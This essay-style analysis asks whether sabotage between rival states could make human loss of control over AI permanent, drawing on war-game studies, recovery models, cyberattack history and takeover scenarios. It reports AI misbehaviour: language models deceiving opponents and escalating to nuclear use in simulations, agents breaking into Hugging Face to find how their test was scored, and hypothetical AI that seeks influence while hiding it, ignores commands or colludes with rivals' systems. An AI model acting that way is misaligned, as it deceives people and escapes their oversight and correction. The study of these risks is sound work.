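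A government that released agents without adequate limits would still bear some responsibility for an attack, even if it truthfully said it had not ordered one. The victim might want compensation or some assurance that it would not happen again. The operator's most useful response would probably be to stop the agents quickly, help repair the damage and allow an inspection. These steps would also make its denial more believable, because a government that wanted the attack to succeed would be reluctant to take them.

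### Escalation between automated systems

People can make these inquiries only if they have time before somebody retaliates. Suppose two rivals each have a system that automatically responds to an attack by inflicting 90% of the damage it detects, so that any exchange should die out. If each system overestimates the damage by 30%, every reply is 17% larger than the attack before it. The tenth reply is nearly five times as large as the original attack, though both governments ordered their systems to do less damage than they suffered. Officials would have ten days to notice the problem before the tenth reply if the systems replied once a day, but only ten minutes if they replied once a minute.

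In the flash crash of 2010, automated systems made each other's behaviour worse. *TASRA* uses the crash as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two US financial regulators, describes how an investment fund's computer program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures in an already nervous market. Other firms' algorithms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. As other buyers withdrew, prices plunged.

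A safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading in those contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover. The halt was automatic, but people had designed it, and people later cancelled trades made at absurd prices.

Rival states lack both of these advantages. No exchange has the power to stop both sides, and nobody can cancel a blackout after it has happened. But each state could build a pause into its own systems. A network has to block an intruder within seconds, whereas retaliation can usually wait for hours or days. A government could therefore automate its defence and still require a person to approve every counterattack. It would be less willing to do so if it feared losing its means of retaliation while it waited.

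AI could also affect escalation by advising leaders or making decisions for them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated conflicts, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a government would probably not choose as an adviser.

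Those models are now out of date, but newer ones have not been clearly more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models could announce one action and take another, and they sometimes did so to deceive their opponents. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply, and no model chose to give in or withdraw.

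These are small numbers of games, and the outcomes may depend heavily on the prompt. A model playing a leader in a nuclear crisis, with nuclear strikes as an option, may produce the drama that the prompt seems to call for. No real country has handed such decisions to a language model. A president also has to consider generals, allies and voters, and would live with the results. A comparison with human players is therefore more informative than the number of simulated nuclear strikes. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the US and China. The two groups often made similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

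A model may also play recklessly because it recognises that it is in a game, but models can't always tell games from reality. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 decided that the real internet was a simulation, partly because the computers it found showed the year as 2026. A model advising a government in a real crisis could make the same mistake and recommend an attack that it would have advised against if it had known that people could die.

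## How damage turns into loss of control

Sabotage leads to loss of control only if the damage takes functions or influence away from people and something then stops them from getting these back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

### Four ways to lose influence

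Some attacks may be too fast for people to stop, so defenders let software block them without waiting for approval. AISI, for example, is adding monitoring that can block an AI agent's action as it happens. This delegates little, because people decide what the software should block and can switch it off. The delegation would be more serious if the software also chose when to retaliate, or which district should lose power to save the rest of the grid. People could take these decisions back if they had time to make them, for instance if engineers had divided the network so that an intruder in one part could not reach the others. If attacks kept getting faster, returning to human approval would become riskier every year.

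People also turn to machines when a human service breaks down or is out of reach. More Americans are bringing federal civil cases without a lawyer, probably in part because people who cannot afford one now draft their complaints with chatbots. Sabotage did not cause that lack of human help, but it could cause a similar one elsewhere. If a saboteur paralysed a benefits office, the government could have to choose between training thousands of caseworkers and buying software that would work the following week. It could still go back to human caseworkers if it kept them on its payroll while the software filled in. Once it had dismissed them, it would have to recruit and train a new workforce to replace software that most claimants might find good enough.

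People can lose influence over a government without handing any of its work to AI. To change what it does, they need to agree roughly on what it is doing and have some way of acting together. The Southern California air board, for example, could not tell how many of the emails it received were genuine. If officials respond to such cases by ignoring their mail, residents lose a way to influence them. Residents could regain influence if officials found a way to check who was writing, or if enough people still took part in unions, churches and town meetings to act through those instead. This route may be the most important of the four, because people also have to act together to retrain caseworkers or divide up a network.

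Skills and manual equipment can disappear too. Minnesota's water operators kept the water flowing in July 2026 because their plants still had manual controls and staff knew how to use them. A utility that builds a new plant may leave out the hand valves to save money, and an operator who has only watched a screen cannot teach anyone to run the pumps by hand. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take over the task. The skill may then decline before AI can do the task well.

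Practice would reverse this loss, and sabotage can force people to practice. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how people lose abilities they delegate to AI. It concludes that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never have to manage without it, and it recommends "fire drills" in which people do the work themselves. An attack that forces operators back to the hand valves works as an unplanned fire drill. Occasional sabotage could therefore preserve the skills people need to stay in control, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

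### A model of recovery

An illustrative model shows when delegation becomes permanent. Let H be the share of society's functions that people can still run themselves. Each year they hand over a share d of these functions to AI systems and take back a share r of the functions they had delegated earlier. Next year's H is then

H − dH + r(1 − H).

H stops changing when people take back as much as they hand over, so that dH = r(1 − H). Rearranging gives

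H = r/(r + d).

If people start out able to run everything and d is 5%, the results are as follows.

| Recovery rate r | H after 10 years | H after 50 years | H in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 62% | 20% | 17% |
| 0% | 60% | 8% | 0% |

The share of functions held by people, H, falls towards zero only if they take none back. Even a recovery rate of 1% leaves them with about a sixth of all functions in the long run. But the three cases differ by only about seven percentage points after ten years, so a society could not easily tell from its first decade of delegation whether the loss would be permanent.

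In the model, sabotage would have to end recovery to keep H falling toward zero. Suppose d and r are both 5% and H has settled at 50% when a wave of attacks raises d to 20% for five years. H falls to 27%. After the attacks stop, it climbs back to 42% within ten years and to 47% within twenty. Even if the attacks never stopped, H would settle at 20%. If the attacks also ended all recovery for good, H would be down to 16% after five years and would keep falling.

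If sabotage only makes people delegate to AI faster, they can later reverse the loss of control, but the loss could be permanent if the sabotage also destroys their ability to take functions back.

H is a crude measure because it counts every function equally. People who run only 17% of functions may still be in control if these include the courts, the army and the power to switch the other systems off, while people who run 60% are not in control if they have kept only cooking, sport and gardening. It also matters whether people cannot take a function back or simply don't want to. Someone who could do their own accounts but is happy to let software do them has not given up any control.

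### What could stop recovery

The model's fixed recovery rate may be too optimistic. In *The enrichment paradox*, people learn more slowly the less skill they have left, so recovery almost stops once a skill is nearly gone. The paper concludes that a society that delegates an ability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it.

Setting r to 10% of H adds the same idea to the model. If d is 5%, H still settles at 50%. But if H has fallen to 1%, it takes about 80 years to climb back to 25%, compared with about seven years when r stays at 5%. Continuing attacks also become more dangerous. If they hold d at 20%, H falls to zero instead of settling at 20%. This version supports the sabotage claim much better than the original, because faster delegation alone can make the loss permanent.

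Most skills probably don't work this way. People can learn from manuals, retired workers, other countries or the AI system itself. A country that had forgotten bookkeeping could probably train new bookkeepers within a few years. Slow recovery is more plausible for skills that people learn mainly by working beside somebody experienced, such as running an old chemical plant. The estimate of centuries follows from the form of the paper's learning equation, and the paper presents slow recovery as a prediction to test.

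Cost could also prevent recovery. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would take so much money for so long that institutions would rationally refuse. The paper does not establish where this threshold lies for any real system.

Rivalry makes returning to human control more dangerous, because an opponent may attack during the changeover. Suppose a country needs two years to return its air defences to human crews, and each year there is a 10% chance that its rival attacks because the defences are weaker. The government would have to accept a 19% chance of attack over the two years. It might reasonably keep the automated system even if its officers knew how to do without it. If both countries made the change together, much of this risk would disappear.

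People may not understand the work they would need to take back from AI. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, observes that people who deploy AI in a field often have to understand that field well, but that AI could take over deployment too. A ministry might then depend on software that no person had ever understood well enough to replace.

Those who benefit from delegation may resist its reversal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world with 100 billion AI workers and argued that people would eventually be unable to roll this back, because almost everyone doing anything would oppose it. Most of these opponents would be AI systems, so the argument assumes that they would care about the outcome and could act on it. Human owners could also resist without help from AI. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which used its money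 for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes.

Official complaints procedures may not help much. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes "legitimacy laundering" in an imagined future around 2049. An institution sets up a formal way to object to AI decisions, then uses its existence to justify delegating more to AI. Almost no objections succeed, and the auditors are AI systems too. For now, it would be useful to measure the share of objections that succeed, although a low share could also mean that the decisions were good.

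### Failure during a crisis

The best-known account of failed recovery is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Its two parts make different assumptions about AI.

In the first part, AI systems have no hidden aims. They are very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, but reaching those goals gradually stops giving people what they want. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints, for example, may end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to reason about, and millions of them, each pursuing a simple goal, together oppose any large attempt at reform. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone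 wrong.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while this is the best way to gain influence, so people trust them with more. Eventually, society can no longer recover if many automated systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well, because they can do better by competing for control after a catastrophe.

Christiano expects such a catastrophe during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would be hardest then. A few automated systems react badly to the shock and make it worse, which leaves other systems facing conditions unlike those they learned from, and they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Blackouts and wars can escalate this way as well, but after this kind of catastrophe, powerful systems that people cannot remove remain in place.

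In this account, sabotage matters because an attack could turn a dangerous dependence into a permanent loss. A recovery rate above zero may not be enough to prevent that loss. Suppose people need to run at least 30% of functions themselves to survive a general failure of automation. In the original model, if d is 5% and r is 1%, H falls below that level after about 30 years, long before it settles at 17%. People could therefore survive an attack in year 20 but might not survive the same attack in year 40.

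The argument depends mostly on the assumption that AI systems seek influence. If they didn't, the survivors of an automation failure might face years of hardship, but nothing would be working to keep them from rebuilding. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, although he finds it very plausible that it would by default. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are weak evidence that training produces such systems, because they were looking for information about how their test was scored and showed no clear sign of seeking lasting power.

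He also worries that people who are good at fixing small failures may never experience a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act. Rivals who sabotage each other's automated systems might provide that warning. Whether it helped would depend on the response. A government whose AI systems were attacked could restore human backups, or it could buy more AI to protect those systems.

### Many small harms

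*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. This "accumulative" risk does not require an AI system that seeks power. The paper contrasts it with the usual picture of a single decisive catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI.

Its main example is a scenario set in 2040, in which AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible and surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Criminals routinely hack household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc that fight each other with automated sanctions and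 digital blockades.

An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots break out. People distrust each other and their governments too much to organise a response. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail as conditions change, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. People might have been able to manage each problem separately, but together the problems overwhelm their ability to respond.

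This account is the closest to the sabotage claim, because it combines deliberate attacks, institutional decay and rivalry between states, but it ends in collapse rather than rule by AI systems. It also explains the breakdown much better than it explains why nobody could rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect harm to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect it to last, since most countries resumed ordinary life within a few years of the pandemic.

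Interconnection can also help survivors, because regions with power can send transformers, food and engineers to regions without it. An attack on three continents would leave less help available than an attack on one, but still some. The collapse would be permanent only if something else prevented recovery, such as a war that kept destroying whatever people repaired.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming that AI will keep advancing uninterrupted while society changes around it. The criticism seems especially strong in cases of sabotage. Data centres need electricity, cooling water, imported chips and customers who can pay. A blackout long enough to ruin a country's institutions would probably shut down many of the AI systems meant to replace them. Moderate damage, which disrupts offices but leaves data centres running, may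 therefore encourage delegation to AI more than severe damage, which may slow it.

### Dependence without a plot

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a collapse or an AI with its own aims. At first, AI systems write emails and handle routine administration. They then run projects, departments and whole supply chains, working so fast that only other AI systems can keep up. The next stage is "irreversible entanglement", in which people have lost the skills to take over and switching the systems off would cut off their own livelihoods. Governments keep their automated defences because an army without them would be outmatched. Each decision saves time or money and looks sensible when people make it.

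Hendrycks and colleagues compare society's entanglement with AI to its dependence on the power grid, which nobody could switch off without immense harm. The comparison is less worrying than they intend, because people still decide who owns the grid, what it charges and whether its power comes from coal or wind. Dependence on AI would be different if the AI systems also made these decisions, or if nobody could change one part without causing the rest to fail. An electricity company can replace one power station while the others keep running. Whether people could replace AI systems one at a time is therefore more important than whether they could switch them all off.

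Kulveit and colleagues explain why a healthy part of society might fail to rescue a damaged one. Harm can spread through the same connections that people usually hope will protect them, such as state regulation of markets and the restraint of the state by public opinion. A rescue can also shift the burden somewhere else. If AI takes people's jobs and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies, the economic problem becomes a political one, because people depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this pattern mutual reinforcement, and they think it could happen without deliberate action by AI systems, because people and institutions would be following their own incentives.

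Sabotage could cause similar shifts. A government might protect public debate from AI swarms by deciding which accounts may post, and so gain power over the voters who are supposed to restrain it. A company hired to defend the water supply might become too important for regulators to punish. But Kulveit and colleagues describe the connections between social systems as neutral towards human interests, so improvements can also spread through them. A court that protects honest reporting helps voters, who can then elect a legislature that funds the court properly. Because these changes reinforce each other, both decline and improvement become harder to reverse, so a society's current direction matters a great deal.

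*TASRA* illustrates harmful dependence without an attacker through a fictional story about a corrupt mediator. A company sells software that helps institutions resolve conflicts, and neighbouring governments use it to negotiate laws and treaties. The developers treat use as a sign of good performance, so the software learns to increase its own use. It settles the small disputes that annoy individual officials, but the agreements between their governments become increasingly complicated. Eventually, the governments cannot conduct foreign affairs without the software. Trade slowly declines, wars become more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out of the situation.

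The mediator has only learned to keep governments using it, and has no goal of gaining power or causing war. Critch and Russell compare such behaviour to racketeering, where somebody creates a problem and then sells protection from it. Governments tired of sabotaging each other might eagerly adopt such a mediator, since it would produce real settlements at first. They could protect themselves by judging it on trade and peace instead of use, and by keeping some negotiators who could still write a treaty without it. For this scenario to happen, they would have to miss a decline that lasts for years, which is possible if each government blames the others.

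The accounts differ in what they assume about AI systems' own aims and in what prevents recovery:

| Account | AI systems' own aims | What prevents recovery |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, slow version | None beyond the measurable goals that people set | Systems too complicated for people to correct |
| *What failure looks like*, sudden version | Some systems seek influence and hide it | Those systems survive the crisis and resist removal |
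| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | None needed | Many systems fail together |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None needed | Lost skills and the cost of switching off |
| Kulveit and colleagues | None needed | Remedies in one area weaken another |
| *TASRA*, corrupt mediator | To increase use of the product | Agreements that governments cannot manage alone |

Most of these accounts do not require AI systems to have goals of their own. That makes them harder to dismiss, but it also makes it harder to explain why the loss of control would be permanent. If no system is trying to stop people from regaining control, the only obstacles are cost, ignorance and disagreement, and people have overcome each of these before.

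### Could rivals' AI systems cooperate?

If each state has its own AI systems and these fight each other, their rivalry may still not protect people. Groups that fight each other have often cooperated at the expense of somebody weaker. European powers fought many wars among themselves, yet in the late nineteenth century they divided most of Africa with little fighting between them. Their rivalry would usually not have protected an African ruler who relied on it. Competing AI systems might similarly reach a bargain that left people out.

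The comparison is only partly convincing. Rivalry protected some weaker countries. Siam, for example, stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred its independence to a shared border. European governments also already wanted territory for themselves, whereas AI systems would need aims that their owners had not given them, and would have to expect to gain more from a rival's systems than from continuing to serve their own side.

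The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without permission, but they all belonged to one developer and had similar tasks. In other experiments, language models failed to share information with their own group, or deceived each other while playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers. None of these experiments tested whether AI systems whose owners are hostile to each other would make a deal against both owners.

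A deal between rivals' AI systems would also be risky for the systems themselves. If ten systems joined a plot and each had an independent 10% chance of revealing it to its owner, the chance that at least one did so would be 65%. An owner who learned of the plot could warn the others, even its enemies. But copies of the same model may all make the same choice, and the chance of exposure could then be as low as 10%. Rivals who steal each other's models, or build on the same open-weight model, would therefore lose some of the protection that comes from having different systems.

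Harmful cooperation could also arise without a plot. Officials in two governments might each reward their AI negotiator for reaching settlements quickly. Both negotiators could learn that long, vague agreements satisfy the officials, and the result would resemble the corrupt mediator. This seems more likely than a secret alliance, because neither system needs to betray anyone. But a settlement between AI negotiators that ended years of attacks on hospitals would be welcome, provided that people on both sides could understand what they were signing.

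### Delegation under human command

A strong objection is that handing work to AI systems does not mean losing control of them. A general with automated drones still commands them. Shareholders seldom know what a company's staff do each day, yet they receive the profits and can replace the managers. If AI systems obey their owners, a fully automated economy would still serve those owners, who would notice if it began to starve them or waste their money. On this view, damage and delegation risk giving a few people too much power, but they do not take power from everyone.

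The objection holds for most delegation today. Anthropic, for example, could stop its cyber tests as soon as it found a problem with them. For the same reason, low values of H do not prove loss of control. A minister who could remove the software and hire people again still controls a service, even if no person currently works in it.

But leaders need to know what automated systems are doing in order to command them. OpenAI had authority over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but nobody had switched on the monitoring that could have warned staff in time. More capable systems that hid their actions would make this problem worse. If leaders learned about automated systems only from the systems' own reports, they might still have the power to give orders but not know which ones to give.

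Keeping control also requires that orders be carried out. *What failure looks like* describes a quiet version of its catastrophe in which military leaders issue a command and find that the automated forces ignore it. Their attempts to respond depend on other automated systems with the same fault. Leaders could lose control this way even if every law and chain of command stayed the same. This requires AI systems that disobey, so the objection holds if developers can reliably prevent disobedience.

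Rivalry can make it dangerous for governments to use their control even over AI systems that obey them. Two rival governments may each be able to switch off their automated forces, but one that does so alone risks defeat. Strictly speaking, neither has lost control, because they could agree to switch the systems off together and check that both had done so. They would need negotiators who understood the systems, records that both sides trusted and voters who believed that the agreement was real. Sabotage could destroy all of these without touching the automated forces.

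## What restrains rivals and repairs the damage

Many states have been able to hack each other's infrastructure for about two decades, yet few have tried to do lasting damage. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, examined 126 pairs of rival states and found cyber conflict between only 20 of them, most of it mild. They could count only attacks that became public, so they probably missed a lot of spying, but damage such as a blackout is hard to hide.

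### Attribution and punishment

Fear of punishment explains only part of this restraint, because most attackers go unpunished. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), Eoyang, Peters and colleagues estimated that American police make an arrest in about 3 of every 1,000 reported cyber incidents. This rate is far below the one-in-five chance of a penalty that stops sabotage in the contest model's main example. But it mostly reflects ordinary crime, and governments try harder when another state attacks something important.

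Governments can often work out who was behind a large attack, but punishment tends to be slow and mild. Britain and the US blamed Russia's military for NotPetya in February 2018, nearly eight months after the malware spread. France needed only four weeks to accuse Iran of the freezer attack. American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers over NotPetya in October 2020, but Russia does not extradite its citizens.

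Cyberattacks have also seldom led to military retaliation. One reason may be that they achieve little. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) found that hacking had little or no effect on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. People also seem to treat hacking as less serious than bombing. Americans surveyed for *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack of similar size. A government also faces less pressure to retaliate if it has not told voters about an attack. One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging fire.

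Much of this restraint depends on attacks doing limited damage, so it could fail if AI made them deadlier. AI could also make attacks easier or harder to attribute. It can compare malware and network records much faster than people can, but it can also rewrite an attacker's code to remove the habits that investigators use to recognise a group. France relied partly on such habits when it accused Iran.

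### Mutual dependence

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye lists "entanglement" among the things that hold attackers back, because attackers who harm a victim they depend on also harm themselves.

China and the US still depend on each other for important goods. The US restricts sales of its best AI chips, while China can restrict exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, such as gallium and germanium. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes both leaders as determined to avoid a confrontation that would hurt their own economies. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counts new institutions for dealing with these mutual vulnerabilities among the achievements of the leaders' May 2026 summit. The two governments also extended a trade truce until 10 January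 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Yet the United States tightened its chip restrictions only days before the presidents met again in November, and China threatened countermeasures. Dependence seems to have limited the dispute without ending it. The dispute is also over open trade restrictions rather than sabotage, and nobody knows how many cyberattacks this dependence has prevented.

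The protection that comes from mutual dependence may be shrinking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they want to build their own, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thinks the companies are many years behind. If they catch up, China will lose less from damage to the American chip industry. Dependence can also be lopsided. Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how states that control the central parts of a network, such as international payments, can spy on others or cut them off.

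### How quickly services return

Ukraine provides the best evidence on repair, because Russia has attacked its power grid with both malware and missiles. The table also includes two attacks on computer systems, one in Ukraine and one in Ireland.

| Attack | What failed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers, Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Within about six hours |
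| Hackers, substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's power | About an hour |
| Criminals, Irish health service, May 2021 | Computer systems at hospitals and clinics | About four months |
| Missiles, Ukrainian grid, November 2022 | Power for almost 12 million customers | Half within two days |
| Hackers, Ukrainian phone company Kyivstar, December 2023 | Mobile service for about 24 million subscribers | About eight days |

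In 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies, and staff drove to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The hackers had also ruined some of the control equipment, so the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months. Customers had power again long before the companies had repaired their computers.

Crews cannot reset equipment by hand once a missile has destroyed it. After the strikes of November 2022, they patched Ukraine's grid with spare parts and donated equipment. Ukraine could also import electricity, because it had connected its grid to continental Europe's that March. By April 2023 it had enough power to resume exports.

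Repairs then fell behind. Between late March and early June 2024, Russia destroyed about 9 gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. To keep up, crews would have had to restore roughly 0.8 gigawatts a week. Ukrainians had rolling blackouts for much of that summer. Even a society that recovers quickly from each attack can fall behind if the attacks keep coming.

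The blackouts did not bring down the Ukrainian state or stop people from directing it, which is evidence against a direct path from damage to loss of control. Ukrainians did lose one form of influence when martial law barred the presidential election due in spring 2024, but this was because of the invasion, not the damaged grid. However, Ukraine had rich allies with working factories, which two blocs attacking each other might not have.

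In Ireland, doctors went back to pen and paper and hospitals cancelled many appointments. The criminals handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring the systems took until September. Offices that depend on data may therefore recover more slowly than power networks, and the clearest cases of AI helping attackers by late 2026 were in such offices.

AI could speed up repair by searching damaged systems for hidden malware or working out which substations to restart first. It could also make repair harder if nobody on the staff knew how to run the service by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did in 2015.

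### Rivalry as protection

The rivalry that motivates sabotage has sometimes given ordinary people more power. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European rulers needed money, food and soldiers for their wars from people who resisted giving them up. Since taking everything by force was expensive, rulers bargained. They accepted assemblies that approved taxes and courts that limited what officials could do, though none of them had set out to build representative government.

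The bargain depended on what people could refuse. In Russia, where there was less trade to tax, rulers got grain and recruits by strengthening landlords' power over their serfs. Tilly also thought that many newer states skipped this bargaining. Foreign powers supplied them with weapons and training, so their armies grew strong without needing much from the population. A government that buys autonomous weapons would be in a similar position.

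Something like Tilly's bargain still happens. In July 2025, Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a law that gave the prosecutor general power over two anti-corruption agencies. Protests began the same day, and parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later. The government needed soldiers and taxes from its people, so it had good reason to listen to them. But it also needed money from the European Union, whose officials had objected to the law.

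In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the effect of war depends on how the strength of the state already compares with that of society. In their account, people are free only where a state is strong enough to enforce laws and society is organised enough to control the state. When the two are fairly balanced, each pushes the other to become more capable. When one falls far behind, it tends to give up, like the weaker rival in an unequal contest. War makes rulers everywhere want a stronger state, but Swiss communities built a common state and kept control of it, while Prussia became more despotic and Montenegro hardly built a state at all.

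AI could strengthen both the state and society. Police can use it to search millions of messages, and a residents' group can use it to check a city budget that it could never have afforded to audit. The balance between state and society depends on which gains faster. If the two start out equal, and AI makes the state 10% more capable each year but society only 3%, the state will be nearly twice as capable as society after ten years.

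Both arguments weaken when rulers need fewer people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) found that railways had made mass armies practical and that later weapons made them less useful. Many Western countries ended conscription after the Cold War, and none took away the vote as a result. This suggests that rights can outlast the military need that helped create them. But those governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and no one has yet seen what happens when a government needs neither.

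Competition between states has also protected people by giving them somewhere to go. When France outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, Brandenburg-Prussia invited the refugees in, partly because it wanted their skills. A state whose factories and offices run on AI would gain less from taking in such people.

### Several AI powers or one

Even powers that need no one's labour might restrain each other. A single power with an overwhelming lead in AI could do as it liked, whereas several could expose one another's abuses and join forces against an aggressor. They would also be less likely to all make the same mistake. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, warns in *My techno-optimism* (2023) against concentrating control of powerful AI, and wants people to favour technologies that help defenders, so that smaller powers can survive.

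Suppose each power has an independent 30% chance of turning tyrannical or losing control of its AI. With one power, the chance of disaster is 30%. If there are five equal powers and any three can restrain the other two, disaster requires at least three to go wrong, and the chance falls to about 16%. But if any one of them can ruin the world alone, for instance with a biological weapon, the chance rises to about 83%. The case for several powers therefore depends on whether the others can contain the worst one.

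The 30% figure would also probably differ between the two situations. Powers that fear falling behind may take more risks with safety than a single power would, while a single power with nobody to answer to may become more tyrannical. Five powers that run copies of the same model would not fail independently. Several powers seem safer than one only if defence is reasonably effective, their AI systems differ and they are not racing to attack first.

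### Slow adoption

All these restraints have more time to work if institutions adopt AI slowly, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption tends to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to rearrange their buildings and production around it. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people.

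Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable system gets power only if people grant it power. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They favour making societies more resilient, partly by spreading defensive tools widely, over restricting AI to a few trusted organisations. On their account, people would still control most functions if repeated sabotage occurred, and a government would have years to notice that it was delegating too much to AI.

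The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people took up chatbots very quickly, in medicine and law as well as at home, and that AI might speed up its own research and adoption in a way that electric motors never could. Later that year, members of both camps agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that AI able to do almost everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely it was to arrive soon.

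The evidence from 2026 on how quickly people adopt AI is mixed. AISI's fast-rising results on hacking tasks are consistent with the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect abilities to improve faster than adoption. But some adoption has been fast. Americans without lawyers apparently began drafting complaints with chatbots within about two years, because courts didn't have to reorganise first. Attackers can also start using AI without a purchasing department's approval. Meanwhile, Minnesota's waterworks still had manual controls, and some French supermarkets ran their freezers on obsolete software.

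Slow adoption thus protects societies from handing over too much, but it also leaves them with old, poorly defended equipment while attackers use new tools. This is a problem for a resilience strategy, which needs defenders to adopt quickly. AI developers are another exception, because they adopt AI faster than almost anyone. The attack on Hugging Face began inside one of them.

### Keeping a way back

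Some industries already have rules for working without their usual systems. US grid operators must have a plan for restarting the network after a total blackout, and they must test the generators needed for the restart at least once every three years. A 2019 US law also funded research into replacing some digital grid controls with analogue or manual ones, partly because manual equipment had helped Ukraine in 2015.

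Private companies have also benefited from manual fallbacks. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company refused to pay and ran several plants by hand. It kept much of its production going, although it estimated that the first week cost at least $35 million.

Separating office networks from the networks that control machinery can stop an attack on the first from reaching the second. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, stopped pumping for about five days in May 2021 after ransomware hit its office computers. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, without evidence that the attackers had reached its controls. It might have kept pumping if it had had a barrier it trusted between the two networks. Malware can still cross such a barrier on the laptops and memory sticks that engineers carry between networks. Stuxnet,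 the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably got in that way.

Rules about AI and other software are newer. Since January 2025, an EU law on digital resilience has required banks and insurers to have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The EU's AI Act will require that people can override or stop high-risk systems, though these duties do not apply yet. Neither rule makes organisations keep people who can do the work themselves. A bank could satisfy the first by switching to another software company, and an official who stops an AI system may have nobody to take over its work. It is too early to know whether either rule has preserved any human ability.

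A stronger rule, so far only an idea, would set a maximum time for people to take over a function when AI is lost. A benefits office might have to show that its staff could process urgent claims within three days of losing its AI. Practising this one day each quarter would use about 1.6% of the office's working days. In the recovery model, such drills would help keep the recovery rate above zero. An agency could cheat by choosing a quiet day, so inspectors would need to choose the date.

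### The channel between Washington and Beijing

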